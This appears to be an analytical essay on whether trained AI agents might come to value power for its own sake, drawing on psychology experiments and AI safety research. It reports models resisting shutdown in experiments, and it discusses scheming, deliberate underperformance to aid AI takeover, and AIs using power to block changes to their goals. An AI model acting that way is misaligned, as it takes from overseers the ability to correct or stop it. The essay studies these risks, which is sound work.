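Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by conditioning, had a reason to doubt that learned motives could last. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell because food follows it will stop once the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. By the same reasoning, a learned desire for money should fade when money no longer brings anything else, just as the value of holding compute fell towards zero in the learning table once the job had disappeared. Allport accepted that simple conditioned reflexes die out in this way, but replied that a single accident, bereavement or battle can leave a lifelong phobia even if the original shock is never repeated.

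Phobias may be a special case, however. People who avoid whatever frightened them don't find out that it is now harmless, so the fear has little chance to fade. A miser who never stops saving similarly doesn't learn whether he could have stopped safely.

A motive can also take a long time to fade. Behaviour lasts longer without reward if it was rewarded only some of the time before, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning. Suppose an action used to be rewarded one time in four, at random. Ten failures in a row would then happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so it isn't foolish to keep trying after them. If the action had always been rewarded, a single failure would show that something had changed. Savings are useful at irregular intervals, perhaps in one emergency every few years, so a person might go on saving for decades after the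 need has passed without having come to want money for itself.

It also isn't always clear that the original reward has stopped. In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Judson Brown discusses the idea that money is rewarding because it reduces anxiety. If that is right, every deposit still gives a miser some relief, as it did when he was poor. He would pass the devaluation test only if he kept saving after he stopped worrying.

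William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, raised a different objection. If practice could turn means into ends, people should be most motivated to use the skills they have practised most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for its own sake. Allport found this convincing enough to revise his principle, and now held that a skill is motivating in itself only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk does so for the sake of walking, but once the skill is automatic, the child uses it for other purposes. He thought people stay interested in learning, art and religion because nobody ever finishes them. He also cited experiments in which people went back to interrupted tasks, even trivial ones.

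On the revised principle, money and power are good candidates for hardening from means into ends, since no amount of either completes the pursuit. But the revision counts against one route Kokotajlo described for AI, in which a model gathers resources so routinely that it stops considering why. Allport expected automatic routines to lose any motivating force of their own. An agent that rents servers by rote might be no more attached to renting them than most people are to buttoning a shirt.

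### The raccoon and the coins

A famous animal case looks even more like avarice. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) describe failures in their business of training animals for displays, fairs and television. They had used food rewards to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, usually successfully. For one display, they wanted a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank.

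The raccoon quickly learned to pick up a single coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. The trainers then required two coins per reward. The raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together, "in a most miserly fashion", and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned it nothing, but it did this more and more, and the trainers gave up on the display.

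Breland and Breland attributed the raccoon's behaviour to instinct rather than a love of money. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can take the shell off a crayfish, and this one had begun to treat the coins in the same way. The Brelands called the pattern "instinctive drift", because learned behaviour drifts towards whatever the species does naturally to get food.

The raccoon never faced a devaluation test, since food was available throughout. The Brelands' pigs are more informative because the trainers varied the animals' hunger. The pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. They did this eagerly at first, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. When the trainers made them hungrier, the problem got worse. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins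 about six feet, and it didn't earn enough to eat.

Hunger made the pigs play with the coins more. It should have made them faster if the coins were only a means to food, and it shouldn't have increased their play if they had come to value the coins apart from food. An inborn way of getting food explains both the delay and the effect of hunger. So handling a means can interfere with reaching the end, even when reward hasn't turned the means into an end. This doesn't happen to every animal. In another display, about a fifth of the chickens dragged plastic capsules into their cage and pounded them on the floor instead of pecking them out to the customers.

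Breland and Breland also concluded more broadly that trainers can't treat an animal as a blank slate, and this applies to language models too. The models have no inherited way of shelling crayfish, but they have learned from a vast amount of human text before anyone rewards them for doing tasks. If a trained agent showed an unexpected attachment to resources, the cause might be that text rather than the rewards.

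### Earning more chocolate than anyone can eat

It is hard to prove that a person has too much money, because they might nearly always need it for something. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, and three colleagues designed an experiment in which surplus earnings would have no later use, and reported it in *Overearning* (2013). Bownds (2013) quotes the procedure in a blog post about the paper, also titled *Overearning*. Each participant sat alone at a computer for two five-minute phases. In the first, they could listen to music or press a key that interrupted it with a noise, and a certain number of noises earned a chocolate. In the second, they could eat the chocolates they had earned, but they had to leave any remaining ones behind. They knew all this in advance, and the instructions told them that their only objective was to make themselves as happy as possible.

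Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which people earned chocolates by listening to a noise like someone sawing wood. "High earners" had to listen to it 20 times for each chocolate, and "low earners" 120 times. High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average but ate only 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. High earners listened to the noise at least 214 times, though about 86 would have earned the chocolates they ate. Low earners listened about 300 times. Each chocolate took low earners six times as much work, but the two groups' total work differed far less. Hsee's explanation is that people worked until they were tired of it rather than until they had enough, which he calls mindless accumulation.

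The design rules out several other explanations. Nobody could keep spare chocolates, so they couldn't serve as insurance or gifts. Participants may have been unsure how hungry they would be, but that would hardly justify six extra chocolates. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group, asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied, most often said four.

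The same article describes a follow-up in which participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises they listened to. After twelve chocolates, the computer told some of them that they could earn no more, though they could keep listening. They listened to fewer noises than those without a limit and reported being happier, so evidently people weren't enjoying the work for itself. Status is also an unlikely motive for people working alone, but the computer kept a running count of their chocolates, and some may have treated it as a score.

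So the participants kept pursuing a means after it could no longer serve the end. A second experiment suggests that they didn't want the surplus for its own sake, even though their behavior seems to pass the devaluation test. Chicago Booth Review reports that people earned jokes, all of which had to appear on the screen within three minutes. The best number was 6.6 on average, because any more went by too fast to enjoy. People who started without being asked how many they wanted earned 11.3, while those the researchers asked first earned 6.9 and were happier at the end. A terminal desire for more jokes shouldn't disappear because someone asks about it. The participants seem to have lost track of their purpose and remembered it when asked.

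Tokens may make it easier to lose track of what the work is for. Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, found that people sometimes choose differently when their effort earns points or money to exchange for what they want than when it earns those things directly. One reason is that points can grow steadily when their usefulness doesn't. If every hour of work earns ten points and points buy restaurant meals, the tenth hour adds as many points as the first, but the tenth meal of the week is much less welcome. People who follow the points are still trying to get something they will enjoy, but they have a poor measure of it, as the agent with the frozen value table had a poor forecast of reward.

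Hsee doesn't claim that the chocolate results apply directly to real life. The experiments last minutes, so they can't show what decades of earning do to a person, but they do show that behaviour that looks like greed can appear within minutes and disappear after one question. Turner's weak case, an AI that buys slightly more compute than it needs, could be similar. If so, asking the AI to work out how much compute the job requires before it buys any should remove most of the excess.

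### How often means become ends

Nobody in this literature estimates how often people come to want a means for its own sake. Mill writes of "many cases", and Allport chose examples in which the motive had lasted, so they don't include sailors who came ashore and lost interest in the sea. In ordinary life, most means seem to stay means. For example, someone who has bought petrol every week for forty years stops buying it after giving up driving.

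Unlike petrol, money helps with almost every desire a person has, which was Mill's explanation for why people love it, and the pursuit of it is never finished, which was Allport's. Power has both features too. People also seem to accumulate more when they don't consider how much they need, and to persist longer when the rewards have been irregular.

A person's desire for money can keep growing without becoming a desire for money for its own sake. People get used to what they have and compare it with what others have. *The pursuit of happiness* (2022) studies these two tendencies as parts of a learning system and finds them so useful for adaptive behaviour that they may be deeply entrenched in the human mind. A rich man who wants to be richer than his neighbour still wants money as a means to standing, and he will need more whenever his neighbour gets more.

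There is therefore good evidence that people often keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. The evidence that they come to want it for its own sake is weaker, because habit, worry, a desire for status and inattention can each produce the same behaviour. The most convincing cases would be people who know they have enough, aren't worried about the future or impressing anyone, and still make real sacrifices to get more. Such people probably exist, but neither Mill nor Allport documents one.

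If human motives are any guide to artificial ones, which critics dispute, an agent that needs computing capacity for thousands of different jobs is in roughly the position of a person earning money. Both are acquiring something that is useful for every goal, with no natural point at which to stop. The agent wouldn't necessarily take the immediate pleasure in power that Mill thought people do, so the human love of money is a better guide than the love of power to what training might do to it.

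## The case that a capable planner keeps power as a means

In one experiment, people earned more jokes than they could enjoy, but they earned about the right number when researchers first asked how many they wanted. A good enough planner would consider how much it wanted before acquiring anything. An AI that can work out when power helps, and how much of it, has no need to want power for its own sake. This is the main reason to doubt that training will turn power into an end.

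### Why a means is a different kind of thing

A planner has to distinguish means from ends to calculate a plan's value. The entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* in the online encyclopedia Arbital warns that adding up the value of means can count the same good twice. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 and requires a certain server. The server is then worth up to 10 as a means, but the server and the finished job together are still worth only 10. An agent that also wanted the server for its own sake would overrate every plan that involved acquiring one.

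John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in their 2025 post *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that pursuing a means comes with unstated limits, because getting it mustn't ruin the other things the end requires. Suppose someone cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. They won't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while they are fetching the cocoa, they can't break the eggs or let the oven melt, because they still need both.

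Similarly, an agent that wants capacity for the company's jobs has a reason not to crash the company's network to get it. If capacity became an end, that reason would disappear unless the agent's other values supplied a new one. Hardening would therefore affect how an agent pursues power as well as for how long. But such reasons protect only what the end requires, so wanting capacity for one company's jobs does not by itself give the agent a reason to spare another company's network.

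### What a separate desire would cost

LessWrong's wiki page on instrumental convergence illustrates the efficiency argument with plane tickets. Air travellers all buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, which doesn't mean that they enjoy buying tickets or will take any ticket you offer them. Likewise, an AI that makes paperclips needs no separate desire for resources, and such a desire might lead it to keep resources instead of turning them into paperclips. Chess programs often protect their pawns, but they sacrifice one whenever that makes checkmate more likely. If people could see a program protecting its pawns more than winning required, they would know how to improve on its moves.

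How much a separate desire for power lowers the agent's score depends on the strength of that desire. Suppose the agent with the spare servers gets 10 points for finishing a job and loses half a point for each spare. The first spare helps a lot and later ones help less. In the last two columns, the agent also gives itself a private bonus for each spare, which represents wanting servers for their own sake.

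| Spare servers | Chance of success | True score | Score with a bonus of 0.3 | Score with a bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 85% | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 7.3 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 89% | 6.9 | 8.1 | 9.3 |

Without a bonus, the agent rents two spares. With a bonus of 0.3 per server, it rents three and loses 0.2 points per job, less than 3 per cent of the best score. A bonus of 0.6 exceeds the 0.5 points a server costs, so the agent would keep renting without limit, and training that charged for servers would soon correct it. The efficiency argument is therefore strong only against a powerful desire. The devaluation test could also miss a mild one. When the jobs stop, each server still costs 0.5 points but is worth only 0.3 to the agent, so it lets the lease lapse, as a pure planner would. The desire would show only if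 the price fell below 0.3.

Training might not remove even the loss of 0.2 points, because each attempt scores either 10 or nothing before costs, and luck easily hides such a small difference. The difference would reach twice its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone moves an average, only after roughly 2,300 attempts with two spares and as many with three. A long training run might include that many. But if the developers leave the rental bill out of the score, a third spare improves the score, and no number of attempts will teach the agent not to rent it. A commenter on *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* expects this kind of excess, because seeking power succeeds so often that the AI leans towards it even where something else would work better.

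Planning also takes computation and has limits, and an agent that plans badly can do better if it wants something useful in addition to its designer's goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that hunted worms in a small grid of three dead-end corridors. The designer wanted only for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. From the worst position, the bird had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. With less foresight, it often saw no reward within reach and moved at random. They then added a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently, which made it explore systematically. At moderate planning depths, the bird ate much more, sometimes as much as one that could look two steps further ahead. At eight steps or more, the extra reward made no difference.

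Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from having goals other than its designer's. This supports the efficiency argument for an ideal planner, but such a planner needs more than foresight. In a second experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached it and didn't keep track of where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing, far less than a bird that moved at random. When most of the reward came from trying neglected actions, it ate about one worm every 13 steps. A bird that remembered where it had searched ate one every 9 steps.

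Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the case of power, because their best reward favoured a means. Their simulated agents had to open boxes to get food. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions for the one under which agents ate the most over a lifetime. That function rewarded eating most, but it also rewarded hungry agents more for opening a box than for anything else except eating. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of an agent's life. Agents with the best reward practised opening them anyway, and were ready when food appeared. Under some other reward functions, agents opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

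In both experiments the researchers chose the rewards, so neither shows an agent acquiring a new desire. But they do show that selecting agents by results can favour those that want a means for its own sake, if the agents are limited in some way. Training also selects by results. The LessWrong page allows for such exceptions. Natural selection worked for a long time on organisms that learned by reinforcement before any of them could plan, and it left humans with curiosity as a separate drive. Such a desire becomes less useful as an AI gets better at planning. Whether training would then remove it depends on how much it worsens the AI's results.

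### One candidate among many

Even if training favours wanting some useful thing, that thing needn't be power. Carlsmith (2023) discusses this problem in *Scheming AIs*, while asking whether AIs will perform well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the probability at about 25 per cent for an AI that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods on long, realistic tasks. His main reason is that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power later, AIs with a very wide variety of goals would have a reason to do it.

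Carlsmith then considers AIs that value a takeover for its own sake. One might want AIs as a group to be in charge out of loyalty, whatever they did afterwards. Another might value its own survival and power whatever its goals became, so that an AI that liked paperclips would help a future version of itself that liked staples. Such AIs could scheme without needing power for anything else. But Carlsmith points out that explaining scheming this way means giving up one of the strongest arguments for expecting it, which was that almost any ambitious goal would lead to it. Training would instead have to produce one rather specific goal, and he asks why anyone should single that goal out.

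Suppose training could instil any of a thousand goals with equal probability, and power would be useful for 900 of them. The classic argument that an AI would seek power as a means then applies in 900 cases, and the AI wants power for its own sake in one.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that every candidate goal is equally likely. Carlsmith warns that counting goals can mislead if it neglects how strongly training selects among them. Training would probably favour a liking for spare capacity, which helps with every kind of job, over a liking for tidy spreadsheets. An AI can also have many desires at once, as *AI Goals Forecast* allows, so training could instil a desire for power even if it favours other desires more.

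According to Carlsmith, once an AI understands how its training works, the training might make a very specific goal more likely by pushing the AI towards any goal that motivates it to score well. A desire for power would do that, but so would a desire for its developers to get a raise. Training might also favour an AI that doesn't have to reason much. Carlsmith expects schemers to lose some performance because they must work back from a distant goal and check for chances to escape. An AI that wanted power directly could skip a step of this reasoning, but it would still have to check for chances to escape.

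The different kinds of schemer would also behave differently, so researchers have something to look for. An AI protecting its paperclip goal has to score well, or training may change the goal. An AI that wants AIs in general to take over could do badly on purpose. It might even fake some other fault and give up any chance of its own goals surviving, if that helped AIs take over. Turner's AI, which wants power for itself, would presumably resist being shut down but might not mind if retraining changed its other goals.

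### Why people may be a poor guide

Human examples such as Mill's miser and Allport's banker make it easier to believe that an AI could come to want power for its own sake. But Carlsmith thinks that drawing strong conclusions about AIs from humans risks anthropomorphism, unless someone can explain what causes the human behaviour and why the same cause would operate in AIs.

Curiosity seems to come from evolution. Singh and colleagues review why most psychologists rejected the theory that animals explore only because exploring has previously led to food or safety. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn that connection. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Exploring also stays attractive when it doesn't lead to food or safety, whereas learned rewards tend to lose their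 appeal once they stop leading to other rewards.

Curiosity therefore seems to have changed from a means to an end through evolution, without any animal making that change in its own lifetime. If the human love of power has a similar origin, as some researchers believe about dominance, it is poor evidence about what an individual learner will come to want. It might still be relevant if training an AI is more like evolution than like growing up. It is hard to tell which training resembles more, because it shapes what an AI wants and what it knows at the same time. The love of money is also harder to explain this way, since people did not evolve a desire for money itself.

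People may also come to want means for their own sake because they keep track of their goals badly. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves, and don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate when they know the store has none. But he also thinks the human mind uses a rather ad hoc system to keep track of goals. If means become ends because that system is ad hoc, a well-designed planner wouldn't have the problem. However, nobody designs how a trained network keeps track of its goals, so its system may be ad hoc too.

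Carlsmith concedes that people don't divide their motives neatly into means and ends. They often seek power, or keep their options open, without a clear idea of what for. Some expect to figure that out later. Others can't say whether they want power itself, the status that comes with it, or something they could do with it. An AI might also reason that it doesn't yet know what it values but will probably do better with more freedom and resources.

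He doesn't think these hazy motives add much, because most of them reduce to cases he has already covered. If an AI wants options because it is unsure of its goals, power is still a means and the usual argument applies. If it values options for their own sake, that is another specific terminal goal, and someone has to explain why training would produce it. He allows that some motives may fall between the two, but thinks they would only make the distinction less sharp.

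That is a fair answer to Carlsmith's question of how likely scheming is, but whether an AI wants power as a means or for its own sake matters more to anyone who has to bargain with it. An AI that keeps spare options because it is unsure of its goals should want fewer as its goals become clearer, while one that values the options themselves should want as many as before. An AI that can't tell which kind it is may also be unable to say what would satisfy it.

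### What reflection would do to a leftover desire

A capable planner could also examine its own desires. Suppose the agent works out that it wants servers only because training rewarded it for renting them when there were jobs to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses how reasons to pursue an end give rise to reasons to take the means. With no jobs left, the agent has no such reason to want servers, so it might conclude that the desire is left over from training and drop it.

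This is likely to work if the agent is mistaken about what is useful. An agent that leans towards power because power has usually been useful, like the person with the hammer, is overestimating how much servers will help it, and by its own standards it should correct the estimate. A desire isn't a mistake in the same way, and learning where it came from needn't weaken it. A woman who discovers that she loves the piano because her father used to praise her playing doesn't usually stop loving it.

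The agent might even protect its desire for power. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to guard their goals, because an agent that stops wanting something will probably get less of it, which is bad by its current standards. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. A rational agent could therefore give up a desire for power. But the argument doesn't show that it must, and keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

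One objector, in a forum discussion of the paper, finds it plausible that AIs will have preferences that preserve themselves, because people roughly do and developers will probably build AIs that resemble people in this. The objector writes such preferences as E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], where s_t is the state of the world at a future time t and V_t0 is the value the agent gives that state by its present standards. The agent prefers the plan with the highest expected total of these values over time, even if its standards would have changed by time t.

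Suppose the agent now values each server at 0.3 points a month and can keep five of them for ten months without giving up anything else, for a total of 15 points. If it got rid of the desire and gave up the servers, its future self wouldn't miss them, but the present agent would count the 15 points as a loss. It would therefore keep the desire unless doing so sacrificed more than 15 points' worth of other things it values. A desire for power is also more likely to last than most leftover desires, because an agent that already has some power can use it to stop people from changing what it wants.

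It is hard to say whether an actual AI would keep power as a means or come to want it for its own sake. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines a very helpful agent, built on a language model, that starts to reason about its own goals. Those goals compete in long chains of thought, which are likely to take the agent far from the situations in its training. Herd therefore considers the agent's conclusions very hard to predict, and even a limited memory could give them lasting effects.

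Reflection also requires an agent to see its own motives accurately. Carlsmith gives the example of a political candidate who believes they are running to help people, when they really want the status. Such mistakes can be useful, because sincere people are more convincing. If developers select AIs that pass lie detection, they might end up with AIs that sincerely believe they are aligned. An AI like that could miss a leftover desire for power when it examines itself, and so fail to drop it.

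## The case that it makes no difference why an AI seeks power

Whether an AI's desire for power survives reflection matters only if the desire changes what the AI does. In his reply to Turner, gwern doubts that the desire would change the AI's behavior.

### Insurance and muscles

gwern starts from the work a general agent has to do. It will face a bewildering range of tasks from huge numbers of people, and it will have to deal with other AIs too. It can't say exactly what a reserve of money or compute is for, any more than a household can say which pipe will burst, but it should hold one anyway. gwern compares this to adding validation checks to new code, which usually turn out not to be needed. An agent that never prepared for trouble would fail whenever a machine it knew to be unreliable broke down, and it would be no good for any purpose.

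On gwern's view, both of Turner's predictions already hold, and neither requires a desire for power. People can easily steer language models towards power because they can easily steer them in general, and the models already follow useful rules of thumb that don't belong to any larger plan. If gwern is right, the predictions can't show which of the two accounts is correct, even when they come true.

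He also objects to Turner's suggestion that training might strengthen circuits that "prioritize" power for the AI's own sake. gwern answers that every system has to stop deliberating at some level and just act. A muscle contracts when it receives a signal, without any reasoning about why, yet the movement serves a purpose. If every part had to understand its purpose, each would need a small reasoner inside it, and so would the parts of that reasoner. So a circuit that pushes towards power without any reasoning about why doesn't show that the agent wants power as an end.

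Another commenter sent this objection to Turner and posted a paraphrase of his reply. Turner said that gwern had taken him to mean nearly the opposite of what he meant. In his view, the circuits are pieces of an algorithm, not agents with desires of their own, and it is the agent as a whole that desires power. He added that the agent just seeks power, without a broader plan that calls for it. Turner conceded that the word "prioritize" might have been confusing. gwern wrote that he didn't understand the reply at all and would have to reread many of Turner's posts before he could say anything useful.

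Turner and gwern seem to be answering different questions. According to gwern, an agent would have the habit of keeping reserves because the habit is useful on average. Turner is concerned with what the agent does once it has the habit. A household buys insurance without expecting any particular fire, but it cancels the policy when it sells the house. An agent might likewise hold servers with no plan for them and still give them up once they couldn't help, which would fit gwern's account. If it kept them anyway, the habit's usefulness would still explain its origin, but the agent would be the kind Turner describes.

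Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests how the two agents might differ internally. According to the paper, a schemer needs some extra computation to make it stop trying to do well in training if this no longer serves its long-term goal. If training never uses that computation, it may atrophy, much as Kokotajlo expects a model to stop reasoning about why it gathers resources. If an agent that rents servers lost the computation that would make it stop renting them, nobody would notice until it was given a task where it should stop.

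### Where the motives lead to different choices

The motives lead to different behavior when the agent has already achieved its end, as in the devaluation test. But a prudent agent that sought power only as a means might still keep a reserve if it doubted that the jobs had stopped.

Wanting power as a means and wanting it for its own sake can also lead to different choices when an agent must give up more to get power than that power could help it gain. Suppose a finished job is worth 10 points and the agent already succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Even a server that removed every risk of failure would add only half a point. If renting the server loses the agent one point, an agent that cares only about the job shouldn't rent it, however useful it believes the server to be. An agent that also values having the server at 0.8 points for its own sake might rent it, because the two benefits could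 add up to 1.3 points. This test works only if the experimenter knows how much the agent could gain, because an agent with a much larger hidden goal might find the server worth renting as a means.

The difference matters most for bargaining when someone offers the agent its end without the power. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 points to the agent, and it has a 75 per cent chance of finishing with its own servers, so it expects 7.5 points. The company proposes that the agent hand over the servers and let the staff finish the job, with a 95 per cent chance of success. If the agent wants the servers only for the job, the proposal is worth 9.5 points and it should accept. If having the servers is worth another 3 points to it, keeping them is worth 10.5 points, and it should refuse even a guarantee that the job would be finished.

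A deal in which a misaligned AI agrees not to take power has the same structure. An AI that wants power only as a means could achieve its goal through the deal without risking a fight, but an AI that wants power for its own sake would have to give up part of what it wants.

But a refusal doesn't prove that the AI wants power for its own sake. If the AI thought the company had only a 70 per cent chance of keeping its word, and expected nothing otherwise, the proposal would be worth 6.65 points, and the AI would keep the servers purely as a means.

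gwern's objection therefore holds for many practical purposes. A spending limit stops both kinds of agent, and records of ordinary work may look the same for both. It fails when developers want to know what to offer an AI, or what it will do after its work is finished.

Shutdown experiments suggest how to tell such motives apart. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

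Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, by continuing to ask for the next task, and the models stopped resisting. Clearer instructions would have given a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake little reason to stop. The models were more likely trying to finish the problems, as instructed. Thorstad cautions that the original study covered only one task, in which nothing significant was at stake.

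### If power is tempting anyway

A terminal desire for power adds more to the danger if AIs without one would rarely seek power. Suppose, for illustration, that hardening happens in one AI in five, and that 95 per cent of those AIs would make a dangerous bid for power. If instrumental convergence is so strong that 90 per cent of the others would do the same, hardening raises the overall figure only from 90 to 91 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the others would, it raises the figure from 10 to 27 per cent. Even with strong convergence, the motive would affect which deals an AI would accept.

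Tarsney's results suggest that the strength of convergence depends heavily on the situation. He describes a position by its lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent there could bring about. Sometimes one position offers everything another does and improves on it in every direction, as more money or compute might. An agent with randomly drawn goals will then almost certainly prefer that position and accept at least a small risk to reach it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

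His proof that power can't rank every pair of positions uses a choice of this kind. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a 50 per cent chance, leaving the rest at one in six each. The better position depends on how many outcomes the agent likes:

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
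|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes all but one outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals couldn't predict which position it would choose. Knowing that the agent had a terminal desire for a particular kind of power could make the choice predictable. For example, if it wanted servers for their own sake and only one position came with servers, it would probably choose that position.

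Convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about nearly any outcome. Tarsney expects such a chance to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects without power or seeking it has severe drawbacks. A deal improves an AI's prospects without power, and good security adds to the drawbacks of seeking it. Security should deter an AI to some extent whether it wants power only as a means or also for its own sake, but a deal that offers only what the AI would use power to get will appeal less to one that also wants the power itself. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AIs will do in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life.

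He briefly considers agents that like or dislike seeking power in itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's values, attraction to power is no more likely than aversion to it. Turner's argument about reinforcement is a reason to think that training makes attraction more likely. But developers can also train against power-seeking, which might make aversion more likely.

### Doubts about convergence

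Thorstad applies his point about competing values to shutdown. Staying switched on might help an agent finish its work but conflict with its respect for what people want, so predicting whether it will resist shutdown requires knowing how much weight it gives each goal. An existential catastrophe would also badly set back many of the goals an AI might have, which gives an AI with such goals a reason not to risk causing one.

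Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, says that the mathematical versions of the argument often prove less than the case for catastrophe requires, for example only that agents tend to keep their options open. He says they also tend to assume agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which can't capture human reasoning, let alone that of something cleverer. And they mostly leave out designers' choices and any moral understanding the agent might have.

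His sharpest criticism is of how *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* counts reward functions. The proof considers the ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent could reach. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, most shuffles put the best reward somewhere else. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent also can't leave, where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting method implies that agents will tend to go there, and so that developers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. Someone might reply that a clever agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but they would then have to give up the counting method, which implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

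Counting possible values also doesn't show which values an agent is likely to have. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but this doesn't mean that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, an AI's training may have made most of the shuffled values very unlikely.

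Turner had already stopped relying on the theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his forum post explaining the result. He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorem describes agents that choose optimal actions under a reward function, but his 2022 essay had argued that trained agents mostly won't pursue reward.

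The note recommends a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, as more realistic. The paper covers agents that choose at random or learn from experience as well as ones that choose optimally.

The original post also says that agents don't usually accumulate power forever. They eventually use it to get what they want, just as people earn money to spend it. An agent that valued power for its own sake would have a reason to hold on to it.

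These criticisms weaken the inference that AIs will pursue power because it is useful. Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking doesn't need that inference, because it is about what training reinforces. So if the critics are right, hardening could account for a larger share of whatever risk remains.

Evidence from one model suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Each version answered the same 76 written tasks, and another model judged whether the answers expressed instrumental reasoning, such as how to avoid shutdown or make copies of itself. After training on example answers, 19 of the model's 76 responses expressed such reasoning. The number rose to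 29 after training on preferences between answers, peaked at 35 early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 9 by the end. In a larger version of the model, it fell from 27 after training on example answers to 17 at the end.

The evidence for the final decline is more reliable than the evidence for the peak, because a second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of the final answers but only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers to problems that a program could check, in subjects such as maths and coding. These problems usually give a model little reason to acquire anything, so the decline doesn't show what would happen if gaining power regularly helped a model succeed.

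## Do trained systems pursue the means when the end is gone?

To test whether rewarding a means turns it into an end, researchers need a system that has often gained from acquiring something, and a situation where that thing is useless. Two teams set this up in 2022 with small agents playing simple games. Researchers have since run many experiments on language models, but few of them remove the end that the means served.

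### Keys, shields and coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless.

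The trained agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though the spare keys brought no reward and collecting them delayed the remaining rewards. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behavior as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn than the real goal because it gives the agent something to aim for more often.

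So a trained agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but it is less clear that this agent wanted keys. Its training was over, so it couldn't learn that the extra keys were worthless, and in this it resembled the agent with the frozen value table. It also had no memory and chose each move from the current image alone. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to chase ones it already had, so this one may have learned little more than to move towards anything that looks like a key.

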